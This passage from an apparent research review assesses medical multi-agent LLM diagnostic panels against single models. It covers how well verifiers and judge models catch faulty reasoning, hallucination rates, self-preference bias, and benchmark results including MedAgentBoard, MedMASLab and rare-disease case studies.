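Models often give flawed reasons for right answers. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questions from the Spanish residency exam for which physicians had published comments on each option. The models had to give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared these reasons with the physicians'. In 13% to 38% of the correct answers, the model rejected at least one wrong option for a reason that the judge model labelled as wrong, a label that also covered irrelevant and overly vague reasons. For example, MedGemma, a medical model from Google, correctly attributed an ex-smoker's newly clubbed fingers to lung cancer, but it dismissed pulmonary fibrosis because it said the disease doesn't usually cause clubbing, when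 it is a classic cause.

The models were no less confident on these answers than on correct answers with sound reasons. The rates come from only 60 to 79 correct answers per model, and no physician checked the judge's grades. The judge marked at least one kind of sound reason as wrong. On a question about diabetic kidney disease, models rejected the statement that heavy protein loss was unlikely, because heavy loss is likely. The physician gave the same reason, but the judge marked it wrong for three of the four models. A verifier with this weakness would misjudge many arguments that rule something out.

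An agent's written argument may also have little to do with why the model chose its answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

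The test may partly measure how easy the question was, because removing one finding is less likely to change a well-supported diagnosis than a shaky one. Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models agreed on 81.2% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their named concepts. However, when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so wording probably accounts for much of the difference between models.

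### How many faulty steps a checker finds

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the faulty step in a medical argument. Its test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and a corrupted copy. Language models inserted 14 types of error into the copies, such as an invented finding, a skipped safety check or a neglected alternative diagnosis. 86 physicians helped review the errors. In one copy, the reasoning relies on an invented result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, and still reaches the correct diagnosis.

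OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best of 20 models prompted to act as critics. In the corrupted chains, it caught 79.0% of the faulty steps and accepted 74.3% of the correct ones. An average corrupted chain has 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are faulty. GPT-5.4 would therefore flag about 2.6 faulty steps and 1.6 correct ones per chain, so more than a third of its objections would be mistaken.

Other critics were much more lopsided. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, caught 85.7% of the faulty steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, accepted 96.4% of the correct steps but caught only 9.7% of the faulty ones. If a panel used either model as its verifier, the penalties would hardly distinguish between agents, because QwQ-32B would object to nearly every agent and Meditron3-8B to almost none.

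Training helps a good deal. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 6,870 further questions with the same kinds of errors. It caught 75.7% of the faulty steps, accepted 95.2% of the correct ones, and raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of the uncorrupted chains. But it caught only 53.4% of the errors in which the reasoning skipped a prerequisite and 68.8% of those in which it skipped a safety check, compared with 97.5% of wrong numbers. Missing omissions is a serious weakness in a penalty, because a convincing argument for the wrong disease may contain no false statement. For example, every fact in the table's argument for a bladder infection is true, but the argument leaves out the negative culture.

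These results probably overstate performance in real use, because the errors are artificial and the trained checker was tested on the same kinds of errors it was trained on.

### Unsupported claims and contradictions in panels

Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, looked at the reasoning that panels produce. They compared a single model with three designs, in each of which every agent runs on the same backbone model:

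- In the specialist panel, a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker answer separately. A moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
- In the debate, three agents read one another's answers and revise them over two rounds, and another call combines the results.
- In the hierarchy, three agents propose answers, three more write improved answers after reading all the proposals, and a final call combines these.

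The backbone models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each system worked on 200 items from each of three tasks: answering exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding the unsupported statements in a discharge summary.

A judge model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, split each written explanation into single-fact claims. On the exam questions, it compared each claim with the case, the options and a physician's explanation of the answer. If these weren't enough to judge a claim, it searched 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. A claim that a source refuted counted as a factual contradiction, and one that no source could support or refute counted as a fabrication. On the two tasks with hospital documents, the judge counted claims that contradicted the documents.

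Logical contradictions needed a separate procedure. The judge compared the claims within each explanation in pairs and assessed whether both could be true of the same patient during the same admission. It then re-examined each conflicting pair alongside the source document and the full explanation, and counted the pair only if the conflict remained. The score is the share of claims that belong to a counted pair.

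There are 36 comparisons between a panel and a single model, covering four models, three panel designs and three tasks. The panels did better on the task itself in 23 of them, but this counts any lead, however small, and chance alone would give about 18. The best panel score on the exam questions was 89.5%, four more correct answers than the same model gave alone.

The rate of hallucination, meaning claims with any of these faults, changed clearly in only 12 of the 36 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. The choice of model affected the rate far more than the panel did. On the exam questions, without a panel, GPT-5.4-mini hallucinated in 15.3% of its claims and Llama 3.2 3B in 29.7%, and no panel changed either rate by more than 5.3 points. In some cases, one kind of fault became less common while another became more common.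 With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the specialist panel reduced contradictions of fact from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims but raised fabrications from 14.7% to 17.4%.

The relation between hallucination and accuracy matters more for the assumption behind the penalty. Models with better scores hallucinated less, with correlations of −0.82 to −0.97 depending on the task. But when Jang and colleagues held the backbone model fixed and compared the four systems built on it, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. These within-model correlations are noisy because each rests on only four points, but they give no sign that systems with fewer unsupported claims get more answers right.

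Adding agents also had little effect, as going from three to seven changed hallucination by half a point or less on average. But replacing Llama 3.2 3B with GPT-5.4-mini as the model that combines the hierarchy's answers cut contradictions of fact on the exam questions from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the six Llama agents beneath it did not help on this measure.

### The judge is weakest on contradiction

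Two of the researchers labelled samples of claims and pairs without seeing the judge's labels. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| What the raters had to recognise | Two humans with each other | Judge model with the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions of fact and fabrications | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claims that contradict the patient's documents | 0.44 | 0.49 |
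| Logical contradictions between two claims | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The judge agreed least with the humans on logical contradiction, which is what a penalty for inconsistency most needs to detect. The humans didn't agree much with each other either, so the task itself is part of the difficulty. Identifying a contradiction often depends on whether two differently worded claims refer to the same thing. An explanation that considers a diagnosis and then rejects it can also count as contradictory, which would again penalise thorough explanations.

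Logical contradictions were also rare. On the questions about discharge notes, between 0.5% and 1.5% of a single model's claims belonged to a contradictory pair. When contradictions are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate could produce more mistaken penalties than deserved ones.

MedCollab's verifier marks each position separately, so it could miss some contradictions. Of the 1,265 contradictory pairs that Jang and colleagues' procedure found, 145 consisted of two claims that each agreed with the source document. Finding such a pair requires comparing the two claims directly.

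### Telling agents about their errors

A panel could use a verifier's objections as feedback without changing how much influence each agent has, as MedLA does. Jang and colleagues tested how well models respond to such feedback. When the judge flagged statements in a single model's explanation, they gave that model the item again with a list of the flagged statements and the type of each error. For the exam questions, the list also included the passage that refuted a false claim. The table gives the share of faulty claims before and after this feedback.

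| Model | Contradictions of fact | Fabrications | Claims contradicting the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% → 2.0% | 11.0% → 7.4% | 7.3% → 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% → 3.8% | 14.7% → 12.3% | 5.0% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% → 7.2% | 14.3% → 14.3% | 6.4% → 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% → 12.6% | 15.8% → 17.0% | 19.0% → 20.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash improved on all three measures. Qwen3-32B improved clearly only on contradictions of fact, and chance could explain all of Llama's changes. Feedback did not clearly reduce logical contradictions for any model. The models removed most of the contradictions on their lists but introduced new ones. On the discharge notes, Llama went from 17 contradictory pairs to 25.

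The models that gained most from feedback were also the ones that panels helped most or harmed least, in the same order. With four models, this is only a hint that panels work through self-correction. The feedback was also better than a real panel could expect, because the judge had a physician's explanation of the right answer to the exam questions. Many verifiers would give the agents very little to work with, since *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that existing medical verifiers typically return only a number, with little or no justification.

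### Agents that rate one another

The strongest results for scoring arguments come from a method without discussion. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), several different models answered a question with step-by-step reasoning. Every model then rated every answer, including its own, from 0 to 5, and the answer with the best combined rating won. The tests were HeadQA (Spanish health-profession exams), MedQA and PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts). The table compares majority voting with peer rating for the same groups of models.

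| Group | HeadQA | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B alone | 83.6% | 79.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B | 80.3% → 85.7% | 76.3% → 81.6% | 67.2% → 74.4% |
| Phi-4 and GPT-oss-20B | 84.0% → 85.7% | 77.8% → 82.2% | 68.2% → 75.2% |
| Llama, Phi-4 and GPT-oss-20B | 84.4% → 84.8% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 73.6% → 77.4% |
| The same three and DeepSeek-LLM 7B | 81.1% → 85.7% | 75.3% → 82.7% | 72.0% → 77.6% |
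| All of these and Qwen2.5 7B | 81.1% → 85.2% | 71.9% → 81.7% | 73.2% → 77.4% |

The gains over majority voting are far larger than those from weighting votes in ReConcile, but majority voting is a weak baseline here. Two voters can't settle a disagreement, and in the larger groups a plain vote gives DeepSeek-LLM 7B, which scores 31.0% on MedQA by itself, the same weight as GPT-oss-20B. On MedQA, every majority vote that Zhan, Zhou and Zhang list scores below GPT-oss-20B alone. Peer rating beats that model by up to 3.7 points, or about 47 questions.

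Some of this gain may come from recognising which models are generally strong. Across the five models, average rating and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Fixed weights based on past accuracy might have captured that part of the gain without any ratings, but Zhan, Zhou and Zhang didn't test them. The rating scale also mixes reasoning with correctness, since an answer the rater believes is wrong can get at most 2 points. Raters therefore have to decide which answer is right, so the ratings are partly another round of voting.

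With five models, the method needs 30 calls per question, five for the answers and 25 for the ratings, while the majority vote needs five. Zhan, Zhou and Zhang didn't test a majority vote that also used 30 calls.

### Step scores as weights in a vote

Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a checker's scores improve a vote. They drew 64 answers to each question from one model, had their trained checker score every step, and gave each answer the score of its worst step. *MAPLE* (2026), another medical system, uses the same rule because a single wrong step may invalidate a conclusion. MedCollab uses an average, which is more lenient.

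They then compared a plain majority vote with a vote in which each answer counted in proportion to its score, and with simply taking the highest-scored answer. These are the results on MedQA:

| Model that wrote the answers | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Highest-scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 76.1% | 73.1% |
| Meerkat-8B (medical) | 75.8% | 76.0% | 70.1% |
| UltraMedical-8B (medical) | 78.0% | 79.1% | 78.8% |

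The weighted vote was also ahead with all three models on MedMCQA, another exam collection, making it ahead in all six tests. The gains were only 0.24 to 1.10 points, and only the largest, about 14 questions for UltraMedical on MedQA, was clearly more than chance after Zheng and colleagues corrected for making six comparisons. Taking the highest-scored answer did worse than the plain vote in five of the six tests.

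The checker had learned from physician-reviewed errors in the same kinds of questions, which prepares it better than a prompt does. If its scores add at most a point, the weights in a panel with a prompted verifier probably add little. The comparison isn't exact, because 64 answers from one model may differ less from each other than the answers of five specialists with different instructions.

### Whether verifiers favour text from their own kind

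MedCollab presumably uses GPT-4o both to write and to grade the arguments, and a model may prefer text like its own. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgements comparing pairs of answers to general, non-medical prompts. No model judged its own text, but answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from a judge of the same family than from judges of the other families.

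Controlling for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced the statistical effect of model family by 61%. This is worrying for a verifier on a diagnostic panel, because the arguments most predictable to it are those it might have written itself, including ones that contain its own mistakes.

Other measurements of whether models favour their own text are mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that of 20 models, eight favoured their own text, nine were biased against it and three showed neither bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. In the peer-rating tests, self-ratings did no visible harm. Dropping each model's rating of its own answers changed average accuracy by half a point or less in the listed groups that included GPT-oss-20B,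 and lowered it by 1 to 3 points in four groups without that model.

If one backbone model runs every agent, a verifier's preference for its own style should raise all their scores by similar amounts. The weights would hardly change, but more weak positions would pass MedCollab's threshold of 0.7. In a panel with several backbone models, the preference would give more influence to agents that share the verifier's model.

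### How well scores predict wrong answers

Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

A model's own confidence is already a fair signal of whether its answer is right. In tests by Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues, this signal scored about 80 for the three larger models and 76 for the smallest. MedGemma was less overconfident than the general model it came from, but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

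*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system for rare diseases in which a verifier confirms, flags or refutes the leading diagnosis, using evidence that ordinary code calculates. Across 1,108 patients, the diagnosing agent's confidence alone had an AUROC of 72.6, and combining it with the verifier's verdict raised this to 78.0. Fixed rules applied to the same evidence did worse, so the model's judgement contributed something. However, flagged and refuted diagnoses turned out much alike, and the developers recommend treating either verdict as a reason to investigate further.

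Sorting scores into accepted and rejected loses information. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which used mathematics problems, a judge's yes or no verdict had an AUROC of 52 to 70, while the probability that the model assigned to "yes" had an AUROC of 70 to 87. MedCollab's threshold also sorts scores into accepted and rejected.

Verifiers do worse at detecting omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether model judges could tell which medical chatbot replies clinicians considered complete. Their AUROC was 49 to 56 on one set of replies and 50 to 66 on another, close to the 50 expected from guessing. The trained checker similarly had trouble with skipped steps.

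Human ratings of medical reasoning are noisy too. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models rated diagnostic reasoning much as panels of experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.66. A second group of human experts reached only 0.31, although it rated 30 cases and the jury rated 300. Reference diagnoses are also fallible. For *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), a clinician reviewed 350 cases and agreed with the diagnosis derived from billing codes in 77.1% of them, so some answers counted as wrong in tests on hospital records are probably right. Clinicians also rated the system's written reasons on 42 admissions and judged about 92% of the diagnostic reasons clinically valid, with or without the verifier.

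Most of these AUROCs compare answers to different questions or about different patients, so they don't show whether a verifier can tell which agent to trust on one case. A system can also use disagreement to search for more evidence instead of weighing the conflicting answers. *From Conflict to Consensus* turns conflicts between a model's candidate answers into search queries, and the model reads the results before it answers again. Across seven medical tests, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over the model alone, though part of that gain may come from the extra attempts and the retrieved text.

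## How panels compare with single models in independent tests

Several researchers have tested panels that other people built, and some gave the single model a better prompt or a larger budget than panel developers usually do.

### MedAgentBoard and the single model's prompt

In *MedAgentBoard*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) compared panels with single models and with conventional software trained for one task. The tasks were answering medical questions about text or images, rewriting research articles for lay readers, predicting patients' outcomes from their records, and automating clinical data analysis. At least three of the researchers had helped to build ColaCare, one of the panels tested, but the paper's conclusions don't favour it.

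The text questions were 200 from MedQA and 200 from PubMedQA. For these, every system ran on DeepSeek-V3, a general model from early 2025, except ReConcile, which combined it with two Qwen models. The paper doesn't report how many calls the panels made, so the table gives the averages that Kim and colleagues measured in a different set-up.

| Procedure | Calls per question | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
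| One answer, letter only | 1 | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Self-consistency, letters only | Usually 5 | 77.7% | 81.2% |
| One answer after written reasoning | 1 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Self-consistency with written reasoning | Usually 5 | 89.9% | 83.4% |
| MedAgents | About 20 | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| ColaCare | Not reported | 84.7% | 83.5% |
| MDAgents | About 9 | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| ReConcile | Not reported | 78.0% | 77.9% |

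Whether MedAgents beats a single model on MedQA depends on how the single model is used. MedAgents scored almost 8 points higher than a single model that answered with only a letter, but 2 points lower than one that reasoned first and almost 5 points lower than one that reasoned first and was sampled several times. Most of the single model's improvement came from writing out its reasoning, which the agents in a panel also do. Extra samples added 2.6 points when the model reasoned and almost nothing when it didn't.

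With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so self-consistency's lead of about nine questions over MedAgents could be due to chance. The test gives no sign that any of the four panels beats a well-prompted single model on exam questions, though it doesn't prove that panels are worse.

On PubMedQA questions that required a written answer, graded by a model, DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.2% when it answered directly in one call. The panels scored lower, with MedAgents at 81.6% and MDAgents at 62.5%. DeepSeek-V3's own score fell to 83.6% when it reasoned before answering, so the judge may have preferred short answers that resembled the reference.

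Panels did better on images. On 200 yes-or-no questions about radiology images, with Qwen-VL-Max reading the images, MedAgents scored 77.1%. The best single-model method, self-consistency with reasoning, scored 69.6%, or about 15 fewer correct answers. The best conventional model trained on such images scored higher than both, at 89.1%.

Zhu and colleagues got a similar result when they asked the systems to predict which of 200 MIMIC-IV patients would die in hospital. DeepSeek-V3 alone had an AUROC of 76.9, MedAgents 81.5 and ColaCare 82.9, but GPT-4o alone scored 86.0 and the best conventional model 94.3. The language-model scores are uncertain by four or five points, so their ranking is tentative, but switching models helped at least as much as adding agents.

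The clearest gain was in data analysis. On records from COVID-19 patients at a Chinese hospital, a multi-agent system called OpenManus built a correct predictive model in 5 of 12 tasks, compared with 1 of 12 for a single model. OpenManus can run the code it writes, while the single model only wrote code, and this difference may explain the gain better than the number of agents does.

### Ten multi-agent systems on eleven tests

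In *MedMASLab*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran ten multi-agent systems on eleven medical tests, using the same small backbone models throughout and no external tools. A larger model judged the answers. The baseline was a single answer from the same model, without self-consistency.

Nine of the ten systems beat the single model with both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the weaker LLaVA-v1.6-7B, but the mean gain was only 1.4 points with Qwen and 1.0 with LLaVA. With Qwen, the single model averaged 54.1% and the systems between 53.2% and 57.3%. With LLaVA, the single model averaged 46.3% and the systems between 45.8% and 49.9%. Zhu and colleagues gained 2.6 points on MedQA from a few extra samples, so a gain this small doesn't show that discussion contributes anything. On DxBench, which tests diagnostic decisions, the systems scored between 61.5% and 65.2% with Qwen, and the single model scored 62.9%.

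Weak models can also make a panel fail. ReConcile has to extract each agent's answer before counting votes. On MedQA, it answered 52.9% of questions correctly with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 10.5% with the 3-billion-parameter version, because 75.3% of runs with the smaller model failed on replies in the wrong format. With LLaVA, the agents in MDAgents often failed to agree or stop, and each MedQA question took about 150,000 tokens, nearly 100 times as many as with the other models.

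Qian and colleagues also tested role prompts by comparing general assistants with agents given fixed or case-specific medical roles. The roles made two systems use many more tokens but did not reliably improve their accuracy. With roles, one debate system used an average of 50,000 tokens per question, and its results were slightly better on one test and worse on another.

### The 302 rare-disease cases

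In Multi-Agent Conversation, several doctor agents discuss a case under a supervisor agent. Its developers, Chen, Yi and colleagues, tested it on 302 cases of rare disease in 33 categories, taken from published clinical reports, and reported in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 that it outperformed single models. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, summarises their finding as better performance than both chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency.

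Almasoud gave GPT-5.1 the same cases, presented as a doctor would see them at a first consultation. The baseline was a single agent that named one disease in one call, without intermediate reasoning or self-consistency.

| Procedure on GPT-5.1 | Calls | Score | Right disease named at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 48.5% | Not measured |
| Hierarchy: a resident lists three diagnoses, a senior resident keeps two, an attending physician picks one | 3 | 50.0% | 54.0% |
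| Collaborative panel: a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist answer separately, then a chair decides | 4 | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial debate: a proposer, a critic, the proposer's reply, then a judge | 4 | 27.3% | 44.0% |

GPT-5.1 judged each diagnosis, giving 10 points for the right disease or a synonym, 5 for a close relative, such as "muscular dystrophy" when the answer was Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and 0 for anything else. The reported score is the average as a percentage of the maximum, not the share of cases diagnosed correctly. The hierarchy's lead of 1.5 percentage points over the single agent equals about nine half-credits of 5 points each.

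Chance could easily produce a lead that small. A score near 50% on 302 cases has a standard error of up to 2.9 points, and the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of up to 4.1 points. The standard error of the difference is smaller if both systems usually give the same answer to the same case, but Almasoud doesn't report how often they did and ran no significance test. The results by category also look like chance, since the hierarchy scored higher than the single agent in 12 categories, lower in 11 and the same in 10. If the true difference were 1.5 points, two separate runs would need about 8,500 cases each for it to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

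The debate's 21-point loss is far too large to be due to chance. Almasoud told the critic to find evidence against the first diagnosis, however strong that diagnosis was. The damage was greatest on easy cases. For allergic diseases, the single agent scored 10 out of 10 and the debate scored 4. Almasoud concludes that the compulsory objections created doubt about clear diagnoses and that the judge often accepted the objections. A verifier prompted to look for contradictions might harm sound arguments in a similar way.

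The "reasoning gap" measures how often a panel mentions the correct disease but gives a different final answer. Almasoud searched each panel's discussion for the name of the correct disease, then subtracted the panel's final score from the share of cases where the name appeared. The gap was 16.7 points for the debate panel, 4.0 for the hierarchical panel and 1.5 for the collaborative panel.

These figures probably understate the losses, because the search counted only exact matches, while the final score accepted synonyms and gave half-credit for closely related diagnoses. If a panel answered "muscular dystrophy" in the Duchenne case without ever naming Duchenne, the case would add to the final score but not to the share of discussions that named the disease, which would shrink the gap. The hierarchy's figures still suggest a limit, since even its list of three diagnoses named the right disease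 in only about half of the cases, and later agents could only remove diagnoses from the list.

Almasoud's results don't refute the original Multi-Agent Conversation results, because Almasoud's collaborative panel left out the discussion that the original panel held. GPT-5.1 may also gain less from a panel than an older model would. Li and colleagues did run Multi-Agent Conversation, on Qwen2.5 72B, to compare it with STAGE-Med. The relative gains they report imply that it scored about 36%, compared with 34% for MIRA, a single-agent method, and 30% for MedAgents. Their team of three unrestricted agents, which worked separately with 24 steps each, scored 38%.

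### Equal budgets for thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking, the working that reasoning models write out before they answer. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the limit. A single agent could use the whole limit in one call, while a multi-agent system had to divide it among its agents.

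The questions were general, not medical, and each required several linked facts. Tran and Kiela used two sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the mean accuracy across all of them. In the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other. The role panel had a solver, a second solver, a fact extractor and a sceptic. Both used five calls, including one to combine the results. In the ensemble, a judge chose among several independent answers, so the method is related to self-consistency.

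| Thinking budget (word-pieces) | Single agent, one answer | Debate | Role panel | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The debate and the role panel beat the single agent only at the smallest budget, which was too small for useful reasoning. The single agent led by about 3 points at 1,000 tokens, but by less than 1 point at 10,000. With a generous budget, the result can fairly be called a tie, although the single agent needed only one call.

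Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was an exception. With it, the debate beat the single agent by 3 to 5 points on the harder questions at every budget of 500 word-pieces or more. Instructing the single agent to consider ambiguities before answering closed much of that gap, and all of it at 2,000 word-pieces. As with MedAgentBoard, part of the panel's advantage came from a better prompt.

Tran and Kiela also compared the single agent with a panel that splits a question into steps and passes messages from one agent to the next. On 1,175 of the harder questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the panel wrong on 124, and the reverse was true on 72. In 23 of those 124, the right answer appeared in the panel's thinking but not in its final reply, which is similar to Almasoud's reasoning gap. The panel wrote about twice as much visible thinking, because the limit was a maximum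 that the single agent rarely reached.

They explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If C is everything a single agent can read, M is a message that an agent writes from C, and Y is the right answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the diagnosis than the file it came from. If the summary for the man with painful urination leaves out the negative culture, an agent that reads only the summary can't recover it. The voters in MedAgents are in this position, since their prompt includes the report but not the case.

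The theorem compares ideal readers, so it doesn't settle the matter for real panels. A real model may find the answer more easily in a short, clear summary than in a long file, and many panels also show every agent the full case. Tran and Kiela tested the idea by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The panel clearly beat the single agent when they replaced 70% of the text with random word-pieces, but the single agent still did better when they only added related but irrelevant sentences. Patient files are usually closer to the second condition, with distractions like the mother's arthritis but few random words.

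### Stronger models

Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, on 190 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They adapted MedAgents to write a full second opinion, which takes 13 model calls when there are five specialist roles and they agree immediately.

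The baseline was the opinion of the most relevant specialist, a single answer rather than several samples. GPT-OSS-120B scored this opinion and the panel's final report from 0 to 3 on several criteria. Averaged over the eight models, the panel's report scored higher on every criterion that applied to both. The gain was 0.38 for factual grounding but only 0.11 (from 1.27 to 1.38) for the quality of the conclusion, which includes agreement with the published diagnosis.

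Even that small gain is doubtful. When Bokov and colleagues checked the judge against physicians on 30 other cases, its average error on this criterion was 1.67. Always answering 1.5 would have given an error of at most 1.5, although the reported figure may include penalties for missing marks. The models may also have seen the cases in training, and the specialists' prompts included the title of the published article.

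Reports didn't score higher after more discussion. Those that the specialists accepted in the first round averaged 2.53, compared with 2.42 after two rounds and 2.44 after three or more. This doesn't mean that extra rounds did harm, because the best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, also reached agreement fastest, in 1.2 rounds on average. It used about 132,000 tokens per case in the version that Bokov and colleagues compared with the specialist's opinion. They also cite a large benchmark of clinical agent systems that found only moderate gains in accuracy for more than ten times the text.

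*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports a small gain for its own multi-agent system over a single agent on 120 questions about check-up results, using recent Claude and GPT models. The multi-agent system scored 1.80 out of 2 and the single agent 1.70, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.01 to 0.19. Serious failures were about equally common, occurring in 16 and 18 answers respectively. The task was to explain results to patients, not to make diagnoses.

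Better models also leave a panel less room to improve the diagnosis itself. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested single models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, compared with 66.4% for GPT-4o, the model MedCollab used. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 is about twice the gain that MedCollab's developers reported on ClinicalBench, although the two tests are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 49.8% of the required tool steps, so a second agent that checks for missing tests may help more than one that debates the diagnosis.

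### Which cases are worth a panel

Independent tests give only weak evidence that panels do better than single models on hard cases. In Almasoud's results, the collaborative panel scored 5.0 out of 10 on respiratory diseases and the single agent scored 1.4. But the categories average about nine cases each, and with 33 categories, a few differences this large are likely to occur by chance. Coburn and colleagues have better evidence, since their panel beat 35 independent samples from the same model, but they were testing their own system.

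The evidence on weaker models is mixed. Panels improved DeepSeek-V3's predictions of deaths, although GPT-4o alone did better than those panels. But Qian and colleagues found the largest gains on MedQA with a 32-billion-parameter model rather than the smaller ones. A panel may help most when its underlying model can follow the procedure and recognise a better answer but cannot reliably find that answer in one attempt.

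Panels seem better suited to making an open list of possible diagnoses, as in the tests by Coburn and colleagues, than to choosing one. When a panel has to narrow the list to one disease, it can discard the right one, as often happened in Almasoud's debate.

A hospital could limit the cost by calling a panel only when a single model is unsure. Hou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Collaborate*, trained a small model to answer questions about medical images alone when it is certain and to call a few expert agents otherwise. They report accuracy competitive with other multi-agent systems, with 72% fewer word-pieces. In training, a right answer earns 1 point if the model says it is certain and a smaller amount α if it says it is uncertain. A wrong answer costs β points if the model says it is certain and nothing otherwise. If the model's chance of being right is p, it earns most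 by answering alone whenever

p ≥ β / (1 − α + β).

If α and β are both 0.5, for example, the threshold is 50%. The formula doesn't account for the panel's accuracy, so a model with a 40% chance of being right would call the panel even if the panel were right only 35% of the time on such cases. To set the threshold properly, a developer would have to run both the single model and the panel on cases with known answers and compare their accuracy where the single model is unsure.

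## Studies with physicians and patient records

Agents on most panels share a backbone model and tend to miss the same cases. Physicians learned medicine differently, so they might catch errors that another copy of the model would repeat.

### Physicians and models in one vote

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each to rank its five most probable diagnoses. Every physician and model answered separately, without discussion,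 and a program combined the answers afterwards.

Zöller and colleagues matched each answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary in which synonyms share one code, to tell when two answers meant the same disease. Comparing the words was enough to match 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a language-processing model picked the entry with the closest meaning, such as "Chlamydial infection (disorder)" for "Chlamydia infection". For diagnoses that word comparison had already matched, the model chose the same code 99.4% of the time.

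A diagnosis then gets points from everyone who listed it. If source j has weight wⱼ and puts diagnosis d at rank rⱼ, the total is

Score(d) = Σⱼ wⱼ / rⱼ.

Suppose a physician and two models, each with a weight of 1, assess the man with painful urination. The physician ranks chlamydia first. One model ranks a bladder infection first, the other ranks a kidney stone first, and both rank chlamydia second. Chlamydia wins with 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points because the models' wrong answers are different. If both models had ranked the bladder infection first, it would have tied with chlamydia at 2 points, and a third model with the same error would have made it the winner.

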